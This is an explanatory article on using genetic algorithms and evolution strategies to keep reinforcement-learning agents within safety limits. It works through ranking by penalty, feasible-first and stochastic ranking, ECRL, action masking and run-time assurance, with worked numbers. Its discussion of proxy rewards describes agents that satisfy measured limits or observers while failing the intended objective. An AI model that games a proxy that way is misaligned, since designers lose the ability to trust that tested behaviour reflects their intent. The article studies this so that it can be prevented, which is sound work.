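# Using genetic algorithms to constrain reinforcement-learning agents

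## How evolution and reinforcement learning work, and where selection can set a limit

A genetic algorithm is a search method modelled on natural selection. It starts with a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, lets the better-scoring ones produce altered copies, and repeats. Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, by trial and error. The agent receives a number after each action and learns to increase the total. *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (Moriarty, Schultz and Grefenstette, 1999) reports that researchers have evolved decision rules for such agents since at least the late 1970s.

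Combining genetic algorithms with reinforcement learning bears on safety because selection can discard a candidate based on anything designers can compute, including whether it crossed a limit. Whether the surviving candidates behave as the designers want depends on what the score measures and the situations in which the designers measured it.

### A robot, a goal and a hazard

In a simple example, a robot moves on a floor of six squares, with a, b and c in the top row and d, e and f directly below them. The robot starts at a and should reach c without entering b, where the floor is hot enough to damage it. It moves one square at a time, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. An episode, meaning one complete attempt, ends when the robot reaches c or after six moves.

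The robot's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. In practice this is usually a neural network, but a small table is enough here. The *reward* is the number the robot receives at each step. Each move gives −1, and arrival adds 10. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode. The route straight across the hazard takes two moves, so its return is 8. The detour through d, e and f takes four moves, so its return is 6. *Fitness* is the score of a whole policy, which an evolutionary algorithm uses to decide which policies survive. Very often it is the return.

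The designers' intended objective is for the robot to arrive undamaged. The return is a *proxy* for that objective, a measurable quantity used in its place. It distinguishes a robot that arrives from one that dithers, but it doesn't account for the hazard, because nobody included it in the reward.

### One generation of a genetic algorithm

The simplest encoding that Moriarty and colleagues describe gives a policy one gene per observable state, and each gene holds the action to take there. The goal square needs no gene, so five are enough. Take a population of four:

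| Policy | a | b | d | e | f | What the robot does | Return | Entries into b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | → | → | ↑ | → | ↓ | crosses the hazard to the goal | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | ↓ | → | → | ↑ | ↑ | starts the detour, then cuts up through the hazard | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | ↓ | → | → | → | ↓ | gets as far as f and pushes against the wall | −6 | 0 |
| 4 | ↓ | ↓ | ↑ | → | ↑ | shuttles between a and d | −6 | 0 |

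The algorithm scores each policy by running it and adding up its rewards. If fitness is this total, the return, selection keeps policies 1 and 2. Crossover cuts both parents at the same point and swaps the pieces. A cut after the first gene gives one child that crosses the hazard (return 8) and another that shuttles between a and d (return −6). Mutation then changes a gene at random. Changing the second child's action at d from ↑ to → gets it to f, where it gets stuck. The right mutation at f would then complete the detour around the hazard. That policy would have a return of 6 and still rank below the shortcut.

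If we change only the selection rule, so that it discards every policy that entered b and ranks the rest by return, policies 3 and 4 become the parents, although neither reaches the goal. A cut after the gene for e joins the first four genes of policy 3 to the last gene of policy 4, and the child takes the detour around the hazard, with a return of 6. If a mutation also changes this child's gene for b from → to ↑, its score does not change, because the robot never enters b. If it did enter b, it would now push against the wall and stay in the heat until the episode ended.

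These numbers keep the example simple, but a real search takes many generations. If every member of a population breaks the limit, the stricter rule leaves none to breed from, which is one reason to rank violators by the size of their violation.

Algorithms also differ in how they select parents. Moriarty and colleagues show a population of five policies with fitnesses 8, 9, 17, 11 and 16. They draw parents with probability proportional to fitness, so the best policy has about a 28% chance at each draw and the worst still has 13%. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, selected more strictly: only the top scorers became parents. Each child copied one parent and added random noise to its weights, and one unaltered copy of the best policy carried over to the next generation. They left out crossover for simplicity. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Policy Optimization* (2019)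 gives another reason to omit it: swapping weights between two neural networks can destroy what both had learned. Even without crossover, Such and colleagues' method trained networks of over four million weights to play Atari games, and on 13 games it did roughly as well overall as the gradient-based methods they compared it with.

### What a policy gradient does with the same episode

Gradient-based training keeps one policy and adjusts its weights. The policy gives each action a probability, and after some episodes the algorithm estimates which change in the weights would raise the expected return. In the classical method, REINFORCE, as Li, Hao and colleagues (2024) write it in *Bridging Evolutionary Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning*, the estimate is an average over episodes of

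Σₜ Gₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability of the action taken at step t, ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely, and Gₜ is the sum of the rewards from step t onwards.

To see the difference from selection, suppose that entering b carries an added penalty of 5 and the robot follows policy 2's route (a, d, e, b, c). Its rewards are −1, −1, −6 and +9, so its return is 1. A genetic algorithm uses only that return. The policy gradient uses the total reward from each action onward, which is 1, 2, 3 and 9 for the four actions. Subtracting the robot's average return from the same square can improve these estimates. From e, moving up into the hazard brings a total of 3, while moving right and then up brings 8. If the policy chooses between them evenly, the average is 5.5. The move into the hazard then scores −2.5 and the move around it scores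 +2.5, so the correction applies to the action that caused the harm.

Reinforcement learning does not always assign credit to actions precisely. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a teaching text on policy optimisation, explains that the simplest policy gradient weights every action in an episode by the whole return, including rewards that came before the action. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) gives the example of an agent that walks through fire and picks up a diamond. The total reward is negative, so a typical policy gradient makes all of the agent's actions less likely, and it may reduce the probability of picking up the diamond more than that of walking into the fire. Averaging out such errors takes many episodes. A genetic algorithm assigns credit to single actions only indirectly, because policies that include a bad action tend to leave fewer offspring.

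Selection can directly apply a rule such as "never entered b", which gives only a yes or no for a whole episode and so provides no gradient to follow. However, Li and colleagues name the difficulty of using states, actions and step-by-step rewards as a major reason why evolutionary methods need so many episodes. Selection also limits only which policies survive testing. It does not prevent a policy from entering the hazard during the test, because the algorithm has to run the policy to find out that it does so. Moriarty and colleagues warn that an evolutionary search will very likely generate some very bad policies, and they recommend searching in simulation.

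### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy also scores randomly altered policies, but it does not breed from individuals. The version that Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested at OpenAI in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* holds a single set of weights θ. In each round it draws n random perturbations εᵢ, runs the policy with weights θ + σεᵢ for an episode, records the return Fᵢ, and updates

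θ ← θ + α · (1 / nσ) · Σᵢ Fᵢ εᵢ

where σ sets the size of the perturbations and α the size of the step. Take two opposite perturbations, ε and −ε, and let the first send the robot across the hazard for 8 and the second round it for 6. The sum is 8ε − 6ε = 2ε, and the weights move towards the shortcut. Both scores enter the update, whereas a genetic algorithm would have kept one policy and deleted the other.

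Such and colleagues class the evolution strategy as gradient-based, because it approximates a gradient by sampling, and call only the genetic algorithm "gradient-free". Some surveys, including one by Li and colleagues, group both under evolutionary algorithms, so a finding about "evolution" may concern either.

Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, point out that an evolution strategy maximises the average score of a cloud of perturbed policies, while the user ends up with the policy at the centre. They built a toy landscape with a ring of high fitness around a hole of zero fitness. With wide perturbations (σ = 0.16), the centre settled in the middle of the hole; with very narrow ones (σ = 0.002), it stayed at the edge. Optimising the average also has a benefit. On a simulated walking task, the evolution strategy's policies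 withstood random changes to their weights much better than those from a genetic algorithm. To apply a limit, though, somebody has to measure the central policy itself, because it can exceed the limit even when all the perturbed copies are within it.

### The constrained decision problem

The penalty of 5 above mixed the hazard into the reward. Safe reinforcement learning, the branch of the field concerned with limits, usually keeps a second account. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the standard form, in which each step yields a reward rₜ and a cost cₜ, and the task is to find the policy π that will

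maximise E[Σₜ rₜ] subject to E[Σₜ cₜ] ≤ d

E is the average over the episodes the policy would produce, and d is the limit. Many versions also give later steps less weight. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a policy as feasible if its expected total cost does not exceed the limit. The constraint violation is the amount by which that cost exceeds the limit.

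A limit on expected damage still allows occasional breaches. Suppose each entry into b counts as 1 unit of damage and d is 0.1. A robot can then take the shortcut in one episode out of ten and stay within the limit. Its average return is 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.2, better than the 6 it would earn by always going round, so the best feasible policy does as much damage as the limit allows. Where a single breach is intolerable, as with a torque that would wreck a motor, the limit has to hold at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues describe such limits as hard to learn and note that engineers often enforce them from outside the policy.

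A common way to solve the problem is to maximise reward minus λ times cost, where λ is an adjustable weight. For the robot, the shortcut is then worth 8 − λ and the detour 6, so it takes the detour whenever λ is above 2. These algorithms raise λ while the measured cost exceeds d and lower it when the cost is below d.

A policy's expected cost has to be estimated from a limited number of episodes. Because scores are noisy, Such and colleagues ran 30 extra episodes for each of the top ten policies in every generation to identify the best one. A policy that enters the hazard in one of every hundred episodes on average would still avoid it in all 30 about 74% of the time. If an experiment counts a policy as feasible because its *measured* cost was within the limit, the claim should include the number of episodes.

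### Four places where evolution can act

Bai, Cheng and Jin (2023), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, describe the combination as an outer loop that varies and selects candidates and an inner loop in which an agent acts and collects rewards. A candidate does not have to be a policy, and the type of candidate determines how a limit can be imposed.

In the example above, each candidate is a complete policy, and the selection rule ranks candidates by their return and cost. Many evolutionary reinforcement learning systems also train some of the policies with gradient updates between rounds of selection.

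Evolution can also work alongside an action filter, a separate component that checks each move before the robot makes it and replaces any forbidden one. A filter programmed with the location of b will stop the robot at the edge of b, whatever move the policy selects. Selection then searches among policies whose forbidden moves are never carried out, so their lack of violations is partly due to the filter.

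A third option is to evolve a safeguard and then freeze it, such as a reflex that turns the robot away when a floor sensor reads hot. Later learning adjusts the rest of the controller but cannot change the reflex, so the protection is as good as the reflex was when evolution stopped.

The candidate can also be the reward itself. Suppose one candidate sets the hazard penalty at 1 and another sets it at 3, and a new robot learns from each. With a penalty of 1, the robot still takes the shortcut, which earns 8 − 1 = 7, against 6 for going round. With a penalty of 3, the shortcut earns only 8 − 3 = 5, so the robot goes round. If fitness counts clean arrivals, the penalty of 3 survives. The designer no longer has to guess the size of the penalty, but still has to decide what the trained robots' fitness should measure. One form of this search uses potential-based shaping, a restricted way of adding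 reward terms.

### Three meanings of "enforces intended values"

The weakest claim that goes by this name is that the agent met a stated numerical limit. For the robot, this means that the counter for square b stayed at zero over a given number of test episodes. This claim is checkable and useful, but an agent can meet the limit and still fail at everything else. Policies 3 and 4 both met it, and neither ever reached the goal.

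A different claim is that people approved of the behaviour. Observers watch recordings and choose the runs they prefer, and their choices become the fitness or the test. They can consider things that no counter covers, such as a robot standing idle at the start. But they can judge only what they see, so if the camera shows b at a bad angle, they will approve of a robot that clips b's corner.

The strongest claim is that the agent does what its designers intended in situations where nobody measured it. Kushwaha and colleagues treat making the reward express the right objective as a separate problem that complements keeping within constraints, so solving the constrained problem does not ensure that the reward is right. Evolution adds another difficulty. Moriarty and colleagues observe that genes with no real effect on fitness drift towards random values, because mutations accumulate in them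 unopposed, and that evolution can therefore find a correct response to a rare state and later lose it. The mutated gene for b is an example. The robot that would have driven out of the heat and the robot that would stay in it have the same fitness, cost and recordings. Starting some test episodes on b would distinguish the two robots and put that gene under selection, but only for that square.

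## Ranking policies by reward and constraint violation

Some policies in a population will usually earn more reward by breaking a stated limit, so whether the limit holds depends on how the algorithm ranks policies. In systems that also train another policy with gradients, the ranking affects the experience that policy learns from.

### A population and a learner with a shared memory

Khadka and Tumer (2018), in *Evolution-Guided Policy Gradient in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a hybrid that several later methods extend. They called it evolutionary reinforcement learning. It has a population of ten policy networks and one further network, the learner, which trains by gradient. One generation goes like this:

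1. Each policy in the population runs for one to five episodes, and its average return becomes its fitness.
2. The algorithm stores every step of those episodes (what the policy observed, what it did, the reward, and what it observed next) in an experience buffer with room for a million steps.
3. The top 10% to 30% of the policies survive unaltered. Selection, crossover and mutation fill the other places.
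4. The learner runs an episode with some noise in its actions, and its steps go into the same buffer.
5. The learner trains on a random batch of 128 steps from the buffer. A second network, the critic, estimates the return that follows an action, and the learner's weights move towards actions that the critic rates higher.
6. Every one to ten generations, the algorithm copies the learner's weights over the weakest member of the population. If the copy scores well it breeds, and if it scores badly selection removes it.

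Khadka and Tumer first tried the combination on a double pendulum that the policy has to keep upright. With a reward at every step, the hybrid and the learner alone both solved the task within 3,000 episodes, while evolution alone took about 22,000. They then withheld the reward until the end of the episode, which could last 1,000 steps. The learner alone now failed, evolution took as long as before, and the hybrid needed fewer than 10,000 episodes. The hybrid also beat the learner alone on all six simulated robots. When they removed selection from the hybrid, performance fell by about 80% on the two robots they used for that test.

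Much of the benefit therefore came from selection, which filled the buffer with steps from high-return episodes. But fitness in this algorithm depends only on the return, so a limit has no effect on which policies survive. Selecting on return alone could mislead the search even without a limit. In two of the tasks, Hopper and Walker2d, the robot earns a small reward for each step it stays upright, and evolution alone settled on robots that balance without walking. The hybrid also got stuck there at first, but the gradient helped it escape.

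### A limit of 0.4 and four policies

Suppose the designers of a walking robot limit its average motor torque to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the population contains four policies, A to D. Policy A is the one to keep because B and C break the limit and A earns more reward than D.

| Policy | Return | Cost | Return − 5,000 × cost | Return − 10,000 × cost | Return − 20,000 × cost | Return − 50,000 × excess over 0.4 |
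|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 | 0.38 | 1,100 | −800 | −4,600 | 3,000 |
| B | 5,000 | 0.45 | 2,750 | 500 | −4,000 | 2,500 |
| C | 7,500 | 0.90 | 3,000 | −1,500 | −10,500 | −17,500 |
| D | 1,000 | 0.20 | 0 | −1,000 | −3,000 | 1,000 |
| Ranked first | C | | C | B | D | A |

If the algorithm ranks the policies by return minus a fixed coefficient λ times the cost, no value of λ puts A first. To beat B, A needs 3,000 − 0.38λ > 5,000 − 0.45λ, so λ must be above about 28,571. To beat D, it needs 3,000 − 0.38λ > 1,000 − 0.20λ, so λ must be below about 11,111. C ranks first when λ is below about 5,556, B ranks first from there to 16,000, and D ranks first above 16,000.

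This penalty lowers A's score for torque that the limit allows. If the algorithm instead penalizes only the excess, max(0, cost − 0.4), A and D keep their full returns. C falls behind A once λ exceeds 9,000, and B does once λ exceeds 40,000. The λ needed depends on how narrowly a policy breaks the limit. A policy with a return of 5,000 and a cost of 0.41 would stay ahead of A until λ passed 200,000.

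A genetic algorithm can use the excess more easily than a gradient learner can, because the excess depends on the whole episode. A learner that gets feedback at each step usually receives the reward minus λ times that step's cost, which adds up to the plain penalty over the episode.

Tuning the coefficient on one task may not help with the next. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove that for two tasks with the same constraint and different rewards, there may be no single penalty that can be added to both rewards to make each task's best constrained policy optimal.

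### Feasible policies first

Designers can avoid the coefficient by ranking every feasible policy above every infeasible one. The algorithm orders the feasible policies by return and the infeasible ones by the size of their violation, which gives A, D, B, C.

*Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wen and Topcu, 2018) builds a version of this rule into the cross-entropy method, a search that draws candidates from a probability distribution, picks an elite and shifts the distribution towards it. The algorithm estimates the return and cost of each policy in the sample. If at least k policies are feasible, the elite is the k feasible policies with the highest returns. Otherwise, it is the k policies with the lowest costs, regardless of return. With the four policies above and k = 2, the elite is A and D. With k = 3, too few policies are feasible, so the elite is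 the three with the lowest costs, A, B and D. The search can therefore start from a sample in which every policy breaks the limit.

*Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020) explains why discarding unsafe candidates can work better than penalising them. Near a hazard, there may be too few safe candidates to fill even half of the elite. With a penalty, unsafe candidates fill the remaining places, so the average of the elite moves towards the hazard and the next sample contains more unsafe candidates. Discarding them avoids this because only safe candidates count towards the average.

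However, feasible-first ranking can produce a robot that does nothing useful. Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints*, applied Wen and Topcu's rule to a planner, which searches for short sequences of actions instead of training a policy. A simulated robot had to reach a goal at the end of a lane while obeying two limits, staying in the lane and avoiding a disc that blocked it. The robot could not reach the goal without breaking a limit, but it could obey both by standing still. In 20 runs with feasible-first selection, it never broke a limit and never reached the goal. With a penalty that weighted both limits equally, it reached the goal in all 20 runs at every tested weight from 0.05 to 2, and crossed the disc every time. At a weight of 5, it reached the goal only twice.

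The stalling also occurs when the limits don't directly contradict the task. In a simulated pushing task where the planner could reach the goal within both limits, feasible-first selection did well and broke each limit on fewer than 1% of steps. As the researchers moved the goal farther away, the block's average final distance from the goal grew from about 21 pixels to 88.

The researchers' own planner ranks the requirements by priority and counts progress towards the goal as one of them. It filters the candidates by each requirement in turn. If a requirement would eliminate every remaining candidate, the planner keeps those that violate it least. When progress came first, then avoiding the disc, then staying in the lane, the robot reached the goal in all 20 runs and never touched the disc, but always left the lane. With the last two requirements swapped, it always crossed the disc and stayed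 in the lane. Two penalty weights did equally well here, but the designers had to tune them separately. A priority order lets designers choose which limit the robot may break, so it is unsuitable when every limit must hold. The planner was also sensitive to its settings. When the researchers reduced the spread of the candidates from 1.00 to 0.75, the robot reached the goal in two of five runs with one order and in none with the other.

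### Stochastic ranking

Policy B is only slightly over the limit and earns far more reward than A. A small mutation might bring its cost under 0.4 and keep most of its return, yet feasible-first ranking places B below even D. Stochastic ranking (Runarsson and Yao, 2000) gives such policies a chance to be selected as parents. *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Hu, Pei and colleagues, 2023) applies it to reinforcement learning.

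The algorithm goes through the list of policies repeatedly and compares neighbours. If both are feasible, the one with the higher return goes ahead. If at least one is infeasible, the algorithm draws a random number. With probability P_f it compares the two by return anyway. Otherwise it compares them by a penalty,

φ = max(0, cost − limit)²

and the one with the smaller penalty goes ahead. The penalty is 0 for A, 0.0025 for B and 0.25 for C. If P_f is 0.4, a comparison of A with B puts B ahead with probability 0.4. The same is true of C against A, although C is much further over the limit, because the size of the violation plays no part when the comparison is by return. P_f therefore controls how much rule-breaking the population tolerates. Hu and colleagues do not report the value they used.

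### A penalty that adjusts itself

When λ adjusts to the measured cost during training, it is called a Lagrange multiplier. After measuring the current policy's cost, the algorithm sets

λ ← max(λ + η · (cost − limit), 0)

where η is a small step size. At any one value of λ the ranking is the same as with a fixed penalty, so A still never comes first. Suppose the algorithm always uses whichever of the four policies ranks first. While λ is below 16,000 that policy is C or B, and λ rises because both exceed the limit. Above 16,000 it is D, and λ falls. A round with D lowers λ by 0.20η and a round with B raises it by 0.05η, so the search settles into about four rounds of B for every round of D. The average cost is then 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.40, exactly the limit, and the average return is 4,200.

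A robot that chose between B and D at random in those proportions would be feasible, like the robot that took the shortcut in one episode out of ten, and it would earn more than A. Lindner and colleagues note that in some constrained problems only randomised policies are optimal. But in this example, designers who keep the final policy from training would usually get B, which breaks the limit.

Real training is less regular than this, but the swings do occur. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its method with two gradient methods that use a multiplier, PPO-Lagrangian and reward constrained policy optimisation (RCPO). PPO-Lagrangian oscillated strongly during training, and both it and RCPO frequently exceeded the limit.

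### How selection can undo the learner's penalty

Hu and colleagues tried adding a limit to Khadka and Tumer's hybrid by putting a penalty in the learner's reward and changing nothing else. They tested penalty coefficients from 0.00001 to 100 on five simulated robots, with a limit of 0.4 on the torque averaged over the motors and the steps of an episode. Coefficients up to 0.1 often gave high returns and large violations, while coefficients of 1 or more usually gave smaller violations and poor returns. No single coefficient suited all five robots.

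With large coefficients, the violation in HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, fell quickly at first, but it rose again between 100,000 and 500,000 steps as the return increased.

Hu and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between selection and the gradient. The learner's reward includes the penalty, but selection still ranks the population by return, so it would rank C and B above A and D among the four policies above. The buffer then fills with steps from high-torque episodes, and the learner has little low-torque experience to train on. Copying the learner into the population does not correct this, because a learner whose torque and return have both fallen ranks low and selection tends to remove it.

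This explanation is plausible, but Hu and colleagues inferred it from the learning curves. They did not report what the buffer contained or how often selection removed the learner. Khadka and Tumer did report removals for the original hybrid, which ranged from about 2% of the learner's copies in HalfCheetah to 76% in Swimmer. Their learner had no penalty, so we cannot use those figures to estimate how often a low-torque learner would survive.

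Other researchers have questioned the shared buffer for reasons unrelated to constraints. *Evolutionary Strategy Guided Reinforcement Learning via MultiBuffer Communication* (2023) points out that a single buffer can hold a poor balance of good and bad episodes, and proposes using several buffers, including one for the learner's own exploration. It also replaces the genetic algorithm with an evolution strategy.

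### Applying the limit to both halves

Hu and colleagues' algorithm, evolutionary constrained reinforcement learning (ECRL), applies the limit to both selection and the learner. The learner and every policy in the population each have their own multiplier. When a policy runs, the algorithm stores each step's cost and the policy's multiplier along with the usual information. Stochastic ranking then sorts the population, and crossover and mutation alter every policy below the elite.

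The learner trains on a batch from the buffer, using each step's reward minus λ times its cost, where λ is the multiplier stored with that step. The algorithm then updates the learner's own multiplier and copies the learner over the lowest-ranked policy. It adjusts that policy's multiplier using the average excess over a sample of 32 recent episodes, which should make the adjustment steadier than one based on a single episode.

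The settings suggest that the learner's own multiplier had little effect in HalfCheetah. It started at 0.001, with η = 0.00001. Episodes last 1,000 steps, so a million training steps contain at most 1,000 episodes. Even if every episode had used the maximum torque and the multiplier had increased after each one, it would have reached only 0.007. The population's multipliers started at random values between 0 and 1, so most of the penalty in the learner's training probably came from them.

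Hu and colleagues compared ECRL with five alternatives: the original hybrid, the hybrid with a fixed coefficient of 0.001, the hybrid with RCPO's multiplier, RCPO alone, and interior-point policy optimisation, a gradient method that adds a barrier term to the objective. Each method trained for a million steps.

In Ant, a four-legged robot, every method met the limit, even the original hybrid, which has no penalty, so this task does not test how well a method enforces a limit. Only ECRL met the limit in Hopper and Swimmer. No method met it in HalfCheetah or Walker2d, although ECRL had the smallest violation in both. The evidence for ECRL therefore comes mainly from Hopper and Swimmer, with some support from its smaller violations in the other two.

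Hu and colleagues present these results as learning curves, without a table of final costs. They used five independent runs for each test during training, but do not say whether they repeated the training itself from different random starts. If they did not, some of the difference between methods could be due to chance. The limit is an average, so a robot that used full torque on 40% of its steps and none on the rest would meet it exactly.

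The ablation, which removed parts of ECRL, better supports the idea of a conflict. One variant had stochastic ranking but no penalty on the learner. Another had the multipliers and the record of recent costs, but ranked the population by return. Both did better than the original hybrid, but neither did well on any robot except Ant. In Hopper and Swimmer, only the complete algorithm met the limit, and its return was not clearly higher than the variants' returns. One would expect this if either half of the hybrid can undo a limit that applies only to the other.

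The ablation does not show whether the multipliers need to adapt. Another variant combined stochastic ranking with a fixed coefficient of 0.001, far below the multipliers' average starting value of 0.5. A larger fixed coefficient might have done as well as the full algorithm, but Hu and colleagues did not test one with stochastic ranking.

### Evolution without a separate learner

The conflict cannot arise if there is no separate learner. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on ECRL, take this approach to scheduling driverless vehicles in factories and warehouses in *Robust Dynamic Material Handling via Adaptive Constrained Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*. The policy assigns transport jobs as they come in, and may assign them only to vehicles that are free. It should finish all the jobs as early as possible while keeping their average delay within a limit.

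Both the finishing time and the delay are known only after the last job, so it is hard for a gradient method to identify which assignments helped. The researchers instead use an evolution strategy, which runs each perturbed copy of the policy on a record of past jobs and sorts the copies by stochastic ranking. The ranks replace the returns in the update, so each update reflects both the reward and the constraint. The algorithm also selects the training records that seem most useful, because a policy trained on only a few may fail on others.

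Hu, Wang and colleagues ran experiments on eight training scenarios and eight unseen ones, and report that the trained policies fully satisfied the constraints. They also report robust performance on 40 more unseen scenarios with added noise. These tests are broader than ECRL's, though they cover only one type of task. As with any evolution strategy, the central policy must still be tested separately.

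### What the convergence proofs assume

A method that succeeds in a few experiments may still fail to find a feasible policy on the next task. Some researchers have proved convergence for constrained evolutionary methods, but their proofs assume conditions that are hard to meet in full.

*A Globally Convergent Evolutionary Strategy for Stochastic Constrained Optimization* (Diouane, Lucchi and Patil, 2022) analyses an evolution strategy with a barrier, which gives a policy the worst possible score if its estimated cost exceeds the limit by more than a small tolerance. The algorithm combines the best perturbations into a trial step and accepts it only if the estimated objective improves by at least κσ²/2, where σ is the step size and κ is a constant. It increases σ when it accepts a step and reduces σ when it rejects one. The tolerance is proportional to σ, so it shrinks as the search converges.

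The proof requires the objective to change smoothly with the weights and the starting policy to be within the tolerance. The error in the estimated return must also be within a fixed multiple of σ² with probability above one half, and its variance must shrink. The error in the estimated cost must be within a fixed multiple of σ with probability one.

Averaging over many episodes can make the estimate of the return accurate enough, but Diouane and colleagues calculate that the number of episodes needed grows as 1/σ⁴, where σ is the step size. Halving σ requires 16 times as many episodes, and σ approaches zero as the search converges. They add that the search still gets close to a solution if the estimates of the return are somewhat less accurate. The condition on the cost is harder to satisfy, because an average over any finite number of random episodes can be off by more than the tolerance.

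A "globally convergent" algorithm approaches a stationary point from any permitted start. No small change within the limit improves the objective there, to a first approximation, but the policy need not be the best feasible one. For example, a robot that stands still could be at such a point.

Diouane and colleagues tested the method on five control tasks with ten random seeds each. It sometimes slightly exceeded the cost limit early in training, but its final policies were within the limit on all five tasks. Constrained policy optimisation, a gradient method, did not keep its cost under the limit. RCPO and a version of PPO with a multiplier kept their costs low but earned less reward on some tasks.

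Wen and Topcu's algorithm does not need a feasible start. They show that its long-run behaviour follows a differential equation, and that the algorithm converges if the equation meets certain conditions. They assume, among other things, that the distribution from which it draws policies keeps some spread in every direction. In their experiments, the algorithm reached feasible policies from both feasible and infeasible starts.

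Neither proof applies to ECRL, which combines stochastic ranking with a gradient learner, and Hu and colleagues do not offer one that does. Stochastic ranking deliberately lets some policies that violate the constraint reproduce, so anyone who uses ECRL has to test whether the final policy stays within the limit.

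## Blocking unsafe actions and checking policies during evolution

Ranking removes a policy only after it has broken the limit in a test. An action filter, which replaces forbidden moves before the robot makes them, can prevent the breach. However, the filter also makes it harder to tell how much of the safety comes from selection.

### Action masking

A mask suits a robot that has few possible actions and whose designers can work out in advance which ones to forbid in each state. The policy network gives every action a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The mask is a list with a 1 for each permitted action and a 0 for each forbidden one. The algorithm adds the logarithm of each entry, which is 0 for a permitted action and −∞ for a forbidden one, to that action's score. Softmax then gives every forbidden action a probability of zero, and the probabilities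 of the permitted actions add up to one.

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) works through an example with four actions that have equal scores. Each starts with a probability of 0.25, and masking the third changes the probabilities to 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33. If the policy takes the first action and receives a reward of 1, the policy gradient for the four scores is 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25 without the mask, and 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33 with it. Because the gradient for the masked action's score is zero, this update does not train the network to avoid that action.

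Huang and Ontañón trained agents with a mask to gather resources in a small strategy game, then tested them with and without it. The mask blocked invalid choices of which unit to command and which to attack. With the mask, agents reached an average return of 40 on every map. Without it, the same agents averaged 33.5 on the smallest map and 17.4 on the largest, where they tried to command an invalid unit about 150 times per episode. An invalid command only wastes a turn in this game, but a forbidden action could damage a machine.

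Penalizing invalid actions worked poorly compared with masking them. On all but the smallest map, penalized agents never averaged a return above 1. Most of them stopped choosing invalid units but gathered almost nothing. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) describes a related problem with training without a mask. As an agent learns to avoid invalid actions in the states it visits, it can also suppress valid actions in states it has not visited, because the same weights determine its choices in both.

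### Run-time assurance

Designers cannot list every action of a machine that chooses, say, any thrust between two limits. They can instead check each action as the policy proposes it. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, examine several versions of this method, which engineers call run-time assurance. The version with a backup controller works like this:

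1. The policy proposes an action.
2. A monitor uses a model of the machine to predict the state that would follow.
3. If the predicted state is acceptable, the machine carries out the action.
4. Otherwise, a backup controller chooses the action for that step. It is usually less efficient at the task, but the designers have built it to stay within the limit.

Hamilton and colleagues count a state as acceptable only if the machine can still stay within the limit from there. A car moving at high speed one metre from a wall has not crashed, but its state is unacceptable because it cannot stop in time. In one of their tasks, a pendulum must stay within 1 radian of upright. The monitor simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps under the backup controller, and rejects the action if the pendulum passes the limit at any point. The monitor can approve a harmful action if the model is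 wrong or the designers left out a hazard.

### Self-Preserving Genetic Algorithms

Robinette, Hamilton and Johnson (2023), in *Self-Preserving Genetic Algorithms for Safe Learning in Discrete Action Spaces*, use both kinds of filter inside a genetic algorithm. The population has 30 policies, each a neural network with one hidden layer of 16 nodes. Each policy runs for one episode with the filter on, and its fitness is its return, which includes a negative reward whenever the filter acts. To choose each parent, the algorithm draws two policies at random and takes the fitter one. Crossover and mutation then produce the children. After up to 500 generations, each policy in the final population runs for one more episode, and the one with the highest return becomes the controller.

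The negative reward is a fixed penalty, and Robinette and colleagues chose its size by trying several values. With run-time assurance, it applies when the backup controller takes over. With a mask, it applies whenever the mask contains a 0, even if the policy would not have chosen the forbidden action.

This difference affects whether selection can favor the safer policy. On the six-square floor from the first example, a careful policy follows a, d, e, f, c, while policy 2 turns up from e into the hazard at b. With run-time assurance, the backup controller takes over once for policy 2 and never for the careful policy, so the careful policy has an advantage. With a mask, both policies incur the penalty at a and e, because both squares border b. If policy 2's second choice at e is to move right, it completes the same detour with the same fitness. Selection then cannot favor the careful policy,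 even though policy 2 would enter the hazard without the mask.

Robinette and colleagues expect masking to make safe actions more likely after the mask is removed, but they do not report testing this.

### Results on three kinds of task

The experiments covered three families of tasks. In CartPole, a cart must balance a pole for 200 steps while staying within a distance b of the centre. In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a grid without falling into holes. In Knapsack, an agent fills a bag with valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. Robinette and colleagues compared their algorithm with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard gradient method that keeps each update small. Both methods used the same filters and reward function.

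There were 24 comparisons. PPO's controllers took 100.0% safe actions in all of them, and the genetic algorithm's did so in 23. The exception was CartPole with run-time assurance and the tightest limit, b = 0.25, where the figure was 96.1%. The returns varied more, as this selection of results shows:

| Task | Filter | Best possible return | Genetic algorithm's return | PPO's return | PPO's training time ÷ genetic algorithm's |
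|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, b = 0.25 | run-time assurance | 200 | 158.5 | 199.9 | 11.7 |
| CartPole, b = 0.25 | mask | 200 | 200.0 | 200.0 | 1.2 |
| CartPole, b = 0.5 | mask | 200 | 200.0 | 196.4 | 0.95 |
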